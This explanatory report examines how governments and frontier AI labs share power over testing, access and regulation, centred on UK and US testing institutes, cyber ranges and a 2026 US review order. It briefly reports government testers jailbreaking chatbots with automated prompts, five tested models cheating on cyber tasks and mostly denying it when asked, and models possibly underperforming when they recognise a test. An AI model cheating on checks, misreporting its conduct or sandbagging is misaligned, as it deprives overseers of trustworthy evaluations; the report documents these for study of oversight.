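# Governments and frontier AI labs: who can test, restrict and regulate the most capable models

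## What is the argument about governments and frontier AI labs?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A small number of private companies build most of these models, and governments use them, worry about them and try to regulate them. Political scientists, lawyers and officials disagree about how this affects state power. Some argue that governments have lost power to the companies one area at a time: testing the models, deciding who may use them, the underlying infrastructure, accountability and finally direct regulation. Others reply that states remain in charge whenever they choose to be, or that states and companies gain power together.

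A frontier lab is a company that can train frontier models. The usual examples are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The word "lab" is a little misleading, since these are commercial firms that sell to consumers, businesses and public agencies, and AI is one of several lines of business for Google and Meta. Thousands of other companies build products on top of AI, but a frontier lab can do the training itself, which takes very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them, a great deal of data and scarce technical staff. A company that rents a model from OpenAI and adds its own interface is a customer of a frontier lab.

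Much of the disagreement is about the difference between legal authority and technical capacity. Legal authority is a state's right to command, forbid or punish. Technical capacity is the staff, access, tools and computing power needed to find out what a model can do and to act on the answer. A state can have plenty of authority and hardly any capacity. For example, a parliament could ban any model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, but officials could not apply the ban without specialists to test whether a particular model does so, access to that model, and machines to run the tests on.

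### From training to release

A lab first pre-trains a model, a long and expensive phase in which the model learns to predict text, and often images and computer code, from an enormous body of material. This produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. In post-training, engineers reward the answers and actions they want and discourage others until the model behaves like an assistant. The lab then runs tests, including dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether the model can help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The lab adds safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters that block certain requests, and its own employees often use the model before customers do. To release the model, the lab usually keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access, sometimes reserving the riskiest functions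 for approved users. A lab can also publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model, but it cannot recall them afterward.

Outsiders can intervene at several points in this sequence. Before training, a government can restrict the supply of chips or, as *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points out, the electricity that data centres draw from public grids. During training, outsiders see almost nothing that the lab does not report. OpenAI, for example, declined to disclose the size, hardware, training compute or training method of GPT-4, which the paper counts as an obstacle to oversight. Between training and release, outside testers can examine the model if they have access, and they learn most from a version without its safeguards. At release, a state can block sales on its own territory. Afterwards, it can investigate, fine or sue the lab, or stop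 buying from it. States can therefore act most easily on physical supplies before training and on harm already done after release, but a model's capabilities first become known between those stages, inside the company.

### The argument, step by step

In its full form the argument has four premises and a conclusion. Each of them could turn out false.

1. States hold legal authority over frontier labs. They can tax, sue and prosecute the companies, close markets to them and cut off their supplies. This would be false if a lab could ignore a lawful order from a state where it has staff, property or customers, and suffer nothing for it.

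2. Only a few firms can build frontier models. A government, a public research body or a broad field of smaller companies that trained one would refute this. So would freely downloadable models that kept level with the best closed ones, because anybody could then hold a frontier model without building it.

3. The same firms control testing, access and infrastructure. They decide who examines a model and how thoroughly, which customers get it, and on what terms a government can keep running systems built on it. The premise fails wherever a state can compel a full examination, can order a lab to restrict or restore access, or can run the systems it relies on without the lab's help.

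4. A state that can neither check a model nor replace the firm behind it must bargain with that firm. The counter-evidence would be a government with no testers of its own and no second supplier that gave an order anyway and saw the lab carry it out on the government's terms.

5. Accountability therefore weakens, and direct regulation becomes difficult. Against this would count cases in which a court, parliament or regulator obtained an explanation from a lab, judged it and imposed a cost that changed the lab's conduct, or binding rules on models that a regulator enforced on the strength of its own findings.

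The argument rests mainly on the step to bargaining, which conflates a shortage of testing expertise with a shortage of suppliers. A government may employ excellent testers and still depend on a single lab, or it may have five labs competing for its contracts and not know what any of their models can do. Even with only five suppliers, a government can play them off against each other, which it cannot do with one. Governments also bargain regularly with arms manufacturers and banks and often get what they want, so the terms of each bargain need to be examined.

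These premises also don't show that power has *moved*, because they describe only the present. Power has shifted only if governments once had something they now lack. Private firms have built frontier models from the beginning, so governments can hardly have lost an ability to test them that they never had. The comparison has to be with earlier technologies, over which governments did have more control.

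### What counts as accountability

Any claim that accountability has weakened needs a definition of the term. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European Union institutions, Mark Bovens complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a minister or even a journalist.

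For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely handing over information because consequences may follow. Bad publicity can be enough, without fines or prison. The forum also need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman who exposes mismanagement, for example, usually relies on parliament to act.

Several things that labs do for the public fall short of accountability in this sense. Publishing a safety report on a new model provides transparency, which Bovens considers necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because no particular forum has to scrutinise the report. Taking part in a government consultation does not count either, because it informs a decision that has not yet been made, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. Voluntary testing by a government could count, since Bovens accepts that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, as with a voluntary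 audit. But the tester must be free to ask difficult questions and reach a verdict, and the lab must face possible consequences from that verdict.

Bovens had officials and public bodies in mind, so applying his test to private companies stretches it. It is still useful, because his three stages show where each shortage weakens the process. A forum that lacks the technical capacity to get facts from anywhere but the lab can hold a hearing, but its questioning will be weaker because it will tend to follow the lab's own account. A forum whose government cannot do without the lab's product may question well and judge harshly, but then hesitate to impose a penalty that would also hurt the government.

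### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is about business in general and comes from *Politics and Markets* (1977) by Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale. Hans Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* reconstructs it at length. Lindblom observed that in a market economy, private managers make decisions with large public effects, such as what to invest in, which technology to use and where to build. Voters punish governments for unemployment and stagnation, but governments cannot order firms to invest and can only offer inducements. Officials who understand this defer to business without being bribed or pressured. Lindblom called the result the privileged position of business and ended the book by concluding that the large private corporation "does not fit" democratic theory.

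On Lindblom's account, a government that hired the best model testers in the world would still want the labs' investment and their models, so technical capacity is only a partial remedy. But Blokland's main example, the Tesla car factory in the German state of Brandenburg, also shows the limits of the privilege. State ministers eagerly courted Elon Musk for the plant, which was to employ 12,000 people at first. Yet by the start of 2022 the authorities had issued only provisional permits, and the factory, which Tesla had planned to have running in July 2021, opened in March 2022. Recent trends may not continue either. In 1977 Lindblom thought the balance was slowly tilting towards government, but according to Blokland, the deregulation and privatisation of the 1980s reversed that shift.

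Ian Bremmer, who founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021) that the largest technology companies are sovereign actors in digital space, where they own the infrastructure and write the rules. His chief evidence was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, when Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off the social network Parler, all on their own initiative. He added that Microsoft, not the National Security Agency, first discovered the Russian intrusion into US government agencies. In these cases companies acted where the state had not, but none of them defied an order. Bremmer also conceded that the companies' servers, data centres, money and people are all on the territory of some state and subject to its laws. A company whose buildings a state can close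 is sovereign only in a weak sense. Daniel Drezner, in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, rejected outright the idea that companies are on a par with nation-states.

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, argues in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026) that the ability to develop new models and insight into their strengths and weaknesses lie mainly with the frontier labs. He writes that the labs understand the technology better than their regulators do, so a government may be unprepared for a breakthrough or miss a weakness. He adds that companies could set technical and safety standards before governments do, and could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content rules.

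Segal supports this by comparing public and private spending. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The ratio is about 33 to one, but it overstates the private lead because the years differ, the federal figure omits military research, and investment is a broader category than research. Both figures are also out of date. For 2026, Segal gives no total but cites OpenAI researchers, who said in February that private spending on advanced AI "plausibly" exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. Those researchers work for one of the companies doing the spending. Even taken at face value, the figures are evidence about who can build frontier models, but weak evidence about who can control the companies that build them,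 and the modest public budget is a choice that a legislature can reverse. Still, the balance of spending does differ from the past, when public money drove nuclear physics, space exploration and the early internet.

Segal himself offers China as a counter-example. Chinese companies also build advanced models, but he writes that the Communist Party is plainly in command there. If the technology alone forced states to bargain with AI companies, China's government would have to bargain too.

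The most recent statement of the argument is *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), by Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore. He argues that states still matter, but that their authority "no longer maps neatly" onto the sources of power, because companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. He finds this mismatch in the wording of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, states commit to bringing their laws on digital technology into line with international law, but only "call on" companies to respect human rights.

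Chesterman's evidence on American policy complicates the argument. Through export controls on advanced chips, the US has shown that it can limit who gets the computing power for frontier systems. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of certain advanced closed models. Its successor declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on chips. The new administration chose not to use this power; no lab had to defeat the government. Any test of the argument therefore has to distinguish what a state cannot do from what it has decided not to do, though the two can look identical from outside.

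### Do states and labs strengthen each other?

Singh and Reuel sort dealings between states and AI companies into four types: a state can strengthen or constrain a company, and a company can strengthen or undermine a state. They object to treating these dealings as a contest in which one side gains what the other loses. In their examples, the second Trump administration strengthened American labs by removing regulatory checks and backing Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure by 2029. The European Union constrains companies through laws that carry fines. The Chinese developer DeepSeek strengthens its state by following official censorship rules and supplying models to government services. Meta undermined the American state when Russian operatives used its platforms to interfere in an election.

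Other writers have also noticed that governments and labs both gain from working together. *Digital Disintegration*, a scholarly article on technology blocs, describes states reasserting authority over digital infrastructure through selective alliances with companies and other governments. Bremmer has moved in the same direction. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), he describes the danger as a fusion of state and corporate power that escapes democratic control in the United States, with a party-run version in China. In that case citizens lose, and asking whether the state or the lab came out ahead overlooks them.

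The four types are a weaker objection to the five-step argument than they seem, though. Almost any event fits one of them, and Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measure of how much power either side gains or loses. Cooperation also doesn't show which side prevails when the two want different things. The Pentagon and Anthropic worked together until they fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the terms of their dependence became clear only then. Singh and Reuel note that a state relying on a company's technology may strengthen itself at first and become dependent on it later. They also raise the opposite possibility, that states may appear to be losing power today only because governments have not yet learned to regulate.

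## Who can test a model for dangerous capabilities?

Testing is a good test case for whether governments can learn to supervise frontier labs, because Britain has been trying to do it since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most advanced models, often before their release, and publishes much of what it finds. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

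Control over testing can mean the ability to design a test, the access to run it, or the power to act on the result. A government can have any one of these without the others.

### From a threat to a score

A dangerous-capability test begins with a threat model, which describes who might misuse an AI model, against whom, and with what skills and access. A novice trying to make a pathogen and a criminal gang already inside a company's network need different help from a model, so testers need a different test for each. States have an advantage here because their intelligence services and weapons laboratories know how real attackers work and where people tend to fail when making a weapon, and much of this knowledge is secret. A state can also give its testers legal protection to handle material that might get a private researcher into trouble. AISI recruits partly from British intelligence agencies,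 according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

The tester then turns the threat into tasks with a definite outcome. In computer security, the simplest are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A more elaborate test is a cyber range, a simulation of a whole network that the model must get through in many steps. Designing either requires security expertise but not access to an AI model, and organizations outside government have that expertise too. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and the private evaluator Irregular runs its own tests.

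A model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. In its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that it timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a time horizon, the length of task (in expert hours) that a model completes with a given reliability. METR, a research non-profit, does the same for software engineering. Anyone with money can hire experts for a baseline, but a two-day task takes two days of each expert's time.

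The tests described so far don't require the lab's help. But a released model refuses many harmful requests, so testing it would measure its tendency to refuse as well as its ability. Testers therefore want safeguards-off access, a version without the refusals and filters, which only the lab can supply for a closed model. They can try to trick the public version instead. The Indian Express describes AISI staff getting a recipe for anthrax out of one chatbot with thousands of automated prompts, and hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest model in about six hours. These attacks provide good evidence about the safeguards but are a poor way to measure capability, because a model that has complied once may refuse again halfway through a long task.

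The next step is elicitation, drawing out everything a model can do. The results depend heavily on how many tokens the model may use (tokens are the fragments of text it reads and writes). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, gave models token budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. Scores rose substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and newer models got further on the large budgets, so a small fixed budget can hide progress from one generation to the next. The team used simple methods and treats its results as a lower bound on what the models can do. A lab can draw out more because it knows which tools and formats it trained the model on and can train it further. If an outside tester finds nothing dangerous, that is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding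 from a lab that tried equally hard.

A program can check whether a model retrieved the flag in a cyber task, but somebody also has to read the logs, because the model may have reached the flag by a route that the tester never meant to allow. AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking only the final outcome can miss a huge error along the way, and that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act, according to the Spanish version of the story in América TeVé.

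Finally, the tester compares the result with a threshold, the level at which someone is supposed to act. Labs have written some influential thresholds themselves. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached that level. Deciding what counts as "novel" or "hardened" takes considerable judgement, and OpenAI makes that decision itself. There is no technical barrier to a state writing its own threshold, but it would then have to decide what to do about a borderline result.

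### Ten attempts at The Last Ones

AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, is explicitly told to attack, and can use up to 100 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the range, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Multiplying the token budget by a given factor added roughly the same amount of progress each time, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest budgets.

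In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic then gave AISI a later saved version (checkpoint) of the same model, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

| Model | AISI reported | Finished | Average steps (of 32) | 95% interval for success rate |
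|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not given | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not given | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 0.3–45% |

The last column shows the interval of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with AISI's results, calculated from the counts with a standard method for small samples (Clopper–Pearson). With ten runs, the interval is very wide. If both versions of Mythos had a true success rate of 45%, they would still differ by three or more solves in about one comparison in four. However, AISI had other grounds for thinking that the newer version was stronger, because it also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never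 done.

Going by the raw counts, a law that restricted any model able to finish The Last Ones at least half the time would have allowed Mythos in April and restricted it in May. But with ten runs, the result would depend on who had the burden of proof. If the regulator had to show that a model was over the line, it could restrict neither version, because both intervals extend well below 50%. Both versions would be restricted if the lab had to show that its model was under the line, while Kimi K3 would narrowly be allowed.

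About a hundred runs would narrow the interval to roughly ten percentage points either side, and runs are cheap. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated enterprise attack at about £65 (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026), so a hundred would have cost about £6,500. Runs on newer models may cost more. Time is probably the tighter constraint, since AISI published its first findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

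A legislature could also choose a rule that needs less precision. An attacker who can keep trying may need to succeed only once, so the law could apply to any model that has ever finished The Last Ones under test conditions. Even Kimi K3 meets that standard. But even a thousand runs would not show how a model performs on networks unlike this one. The range has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network.

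### Tests that wear out

AISI spent the following months on harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger protections than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the security company SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC helped to review its security. No frontier lab appears in either account of the design, which is fairly strong evidence that organisations other than labs can build such tests.

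AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy cybersecurity range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The lower bound of the 95% interval for 12 out of 12 is 74%, so a small sample is mostly not a problem when a model scores far above the threshold.

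AISI called these findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is fair for the models' capability, because a bigger budget or better tools could only help them. But the danger to a real company could be lower than the result suggests. Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also started the models further inside the network than AISI intended.

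In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Three months later, AISI saw the same model take over a hardened network every time it completed a run. The results don't necessarily conflict, because AISI's models accidentally had a head start and "hardened" can mean many things. Still, a government relying on Irregular's result alone would have seen less reason for concern.

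AISI's narrower tasks have also become too easy. In May its longest task took a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time, even under a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. METR's method has the same weakness, since no suite can measure a model that completes its longest tasks. Testers could add longer tasks, but timing ten experts on a 40-hour task takes 400 hours of skilled work. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, and it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's results. If that pace continues, doubling the length of the longest tasks would keep a suite useful for another four or five months, about as long as AISI needed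 to build Zero Energy.

Labs face this problem too. ExploitBench still separated models clearly in July 2026, when the most capable ones achieved the most serious kind of exploit on an average of 20 of its 41 tasks. In September, OpenAI claimed a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. If the claim is right, OpenAI can no longer use the benchmark to tell whether its next model is better.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes reassuring results such as low scores harder to trust, and those are the results a lab would cite in support of a release. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with a customer, or do worse on purpose. It can't fake a success, because a model that took over Zero Energy has the ability to do so whether or not it recognised the test. AISI reports no check for evaluation awareness in its April account of The Last Ones.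 A lab can look for signs of it in the model's internal workings and training data, which gives the lab some advantage over an outsider who sees only the answers, but neither can be sure of catching every case.

### Testing without permission

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the assessment on 23 July.

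The agencies tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and The Last Ones. On ExploitBench, it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, but it didn't achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

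So an open-weight model that was well behind the frontier still finished the range about three months after the first model did. A single success is weak evidence, but Kimi K3 also completed slightly more steps on average than Claude Opus 4.6, AISI's second-best model in April. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the agencies switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison isn't with the products that customers use, and that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench.

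The agencies don't say whether Moonshot cooperated, but they say they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. This suggests that even a released model is awkward to examine while it runs on someone else's machines. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights, which removes this difficulty. A state that holds the weights can run any test it likes, as often as its budget allows, and can train the model to stop refusing requests. AISI had already tested two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 once its weights were released. The state still needs suitable hardware, because Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits each. That requires a substantial machine, but one far smaller than the data centres used for training.

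However, testers get this freedom only once the weights are public, and attackers can download them the same day. It also covers only models that were some way behind the best closed ones in July. A government still needs somebody's consent to examine the most capable models before release.

Whether a country's testers can examine a new model may depend on another government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. AISI's testers were as skilled as they had been in the summer, but they still had no power to insist on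 access. The Zero Energy results show that OpenAI, at least, did not exclude AISI permanently, since AISI tested its models with the cyber safeguards disabled. But the US was using its influence over the labs to hold back Britain, which does not fit a simple account of labs taking power from states.

### Money and people

AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The Indian Express. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 8 November 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, estimates a smaller gap, with AISI receiving "almost six times" the funding and employing more than three times the staff, which would leave CAISI with around 30 people.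 On any of these figures, the United States spends far less on its civilian testers than Britain does, though it has most of the leading labs.

CAISI could easily spend more than its budget, which stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years. A bill in Congress would double that. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount in committee, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which doesn't fit the claim that the company gains from ignorant regulators. A lab can benefit from a respected government tester, because a good result from one is more credible than the lab's own word.

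Most of the extra money would have to go on staff. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. Running the tests costs little by comparison. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy range cost $168, so all twelve runs came to roughly $2,000, while building the range had taken months of specialists' time. Tests of closed models run on the lab's own servers, so a testing body doesn't need a large data centre. Salary isn't decisive for everyone, though. The head of the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards is a Harvard graduate who turned down a career in San Francisco, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models.

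Expertise also seems to help a government body get access to models. The Indian Express reports that by May 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to have received Mythos for safety testing. So the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, had not received it, although the EU is a much larger market than Britain. AISI reports the weaknesses it finds to the lab so that the lab can fix them. This gives labs a reason to work with AISI, but it also means that AISI's access depends partly on remaining useful to them.

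### What happens to the result

AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so its influence depends on others choosing to use its findings. Labs repair safeguards that its staff have broken. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told British organisations to reassess their resilience and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. This kind of response doesn't change the model, but it needs no cooperation from OpenAI and may protect more people than a quarrel with the company would.

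In Washington the testers have had less influence. Transformer points out that neither federal officials nor the labs are legally required to listen to CAISI. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still came out. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports on some AI systems had stopped.

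In June the US government required export licences for Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic withdrew both worldwide because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. CAISI, the US testing body, seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier. Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the government's decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

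## On what terms does the US government see models before release?

American officials see a new model before its release only if the company that built it agrees. Since 2024 several labs have signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate review process, led by security and intelligence agencies, and the White House has kept most of its terms secret.

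### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that later became CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, adds that it would have access both before and after public release, and that the agreements were memoranda of understanding with no legal force. Either company could therefore have stopped providing models without breaking a contract.

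CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Meta, which also trains frontier models, appears in neither announcement.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased advanced models. Companies "frequently", but apparently not always, gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST doesn't say which companies did so. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which would let a weapons laboratory use secret knowledge in a test without revealing it to the company.

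### How the June order works

In May, the White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft of the order after it had already invited AI executives, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump signed the order on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps defend civilian networks) lead the work. They must consult the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI, which NIST had described a month earlier as the industry's main point of contact in government.

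The review begins when a developer asks whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model with the classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides after consulting CISA's director, the president's science adviser and others. Because only cyber capabilities count, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might not qualify. CAISI's agreements cover national-security risks more broadly.

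A developer with a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The purpose is to let defenders use the model early. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might receive such models.

The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a lab planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 1 September. But 30 days is a maximum, so a lab that gave officials access on 30 September would also comply with the order. A month is long enough to run existing tests, since AISI reported on Mythos within a week of its announcement, but much too short to build a harder test if the model beats the old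 ones.

In return for access, the government must meet requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure and "insider risk", the danger that an official or contractor leaks or steals what a company has shared. But the order leaves the details open, and under its closing provisions it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A lab that wanted to sue over a leak would have to rely on its own agreement with the government or on another law.

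### What happens if a lab declines

The order does not penalise a lab that declines. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models they will train in it.

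However, section 3(c) limits only its own section, and the order leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact. If a lab refused to join the voluntary programme, the government could still use export controls against it, stop buying from it or open an investigation. Each step would need its own legal basis, and the refusal is unlikely to provide one.

Several observers doubted that the review would be voluntary in practice. Lennett put "voluntary" in quotation marks on the day Trump signed the order. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed this as an open question. The law firm Ropes & Gray explained how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory without a change in the law. When most large companies join one, it tends to become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a reasonable company.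 If a model later helped someone attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the model's developer had skipped a review that every competitor accepted. Companies that stay out may also face informal pressure. This was a prediction, since the firm wrote it before the agencies had finished the framework, and lawyers who advise companies have reason to stress the risks.

Two later events give the prediction some support. In June the government imposed export licensing on Mythos and Fable, days after CAISI had apparently tested one of them. Any lab considering a refusal would have seen that the administration could disrupt its business regardless of section 3(c), but also that cooperation had not protected Anthropic. In September the White House wanted to review new models before British testers did, and Anthropic held a model back from AISI, apparently without a legal order.

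Still, labs have reasons to want a government tester's approval, so their participation doesn't prove that anyone forced them. Participation is voluntary under the order, but whether it is voluntary in practice will stay uncertain until a large lab openly declines and others can see how the government responds.

### A framework that few people have read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day, staff from large technology companies went to the White House to review it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost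 ‘open’ models*, then reported, citing three anonymous people, that the framework would cover the leading American models and exempt open-weight ones.

The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. News coverage up to 4 December shows no sign that it has done so since.

If the three sources are right that open-weight models are exempt, the review will miss the releases that nobody can undo. The exemption may have practical reasons. Open-weight models have been less capable than the best closed ones, and the Chinese companies that publish many of them are unlikely to submit their work to the NSA.

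Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, has tried to obtain the framework through the courts. On 7 August it asked four agencies for the text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the review. Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to the group's court filing (Protect Democracy, 2026). The group sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It argued that new models were already passing through the review, so the records would lose their value within weeks. It asked for the unclassified material by 30 September, but that date passed with no public sign of the text.

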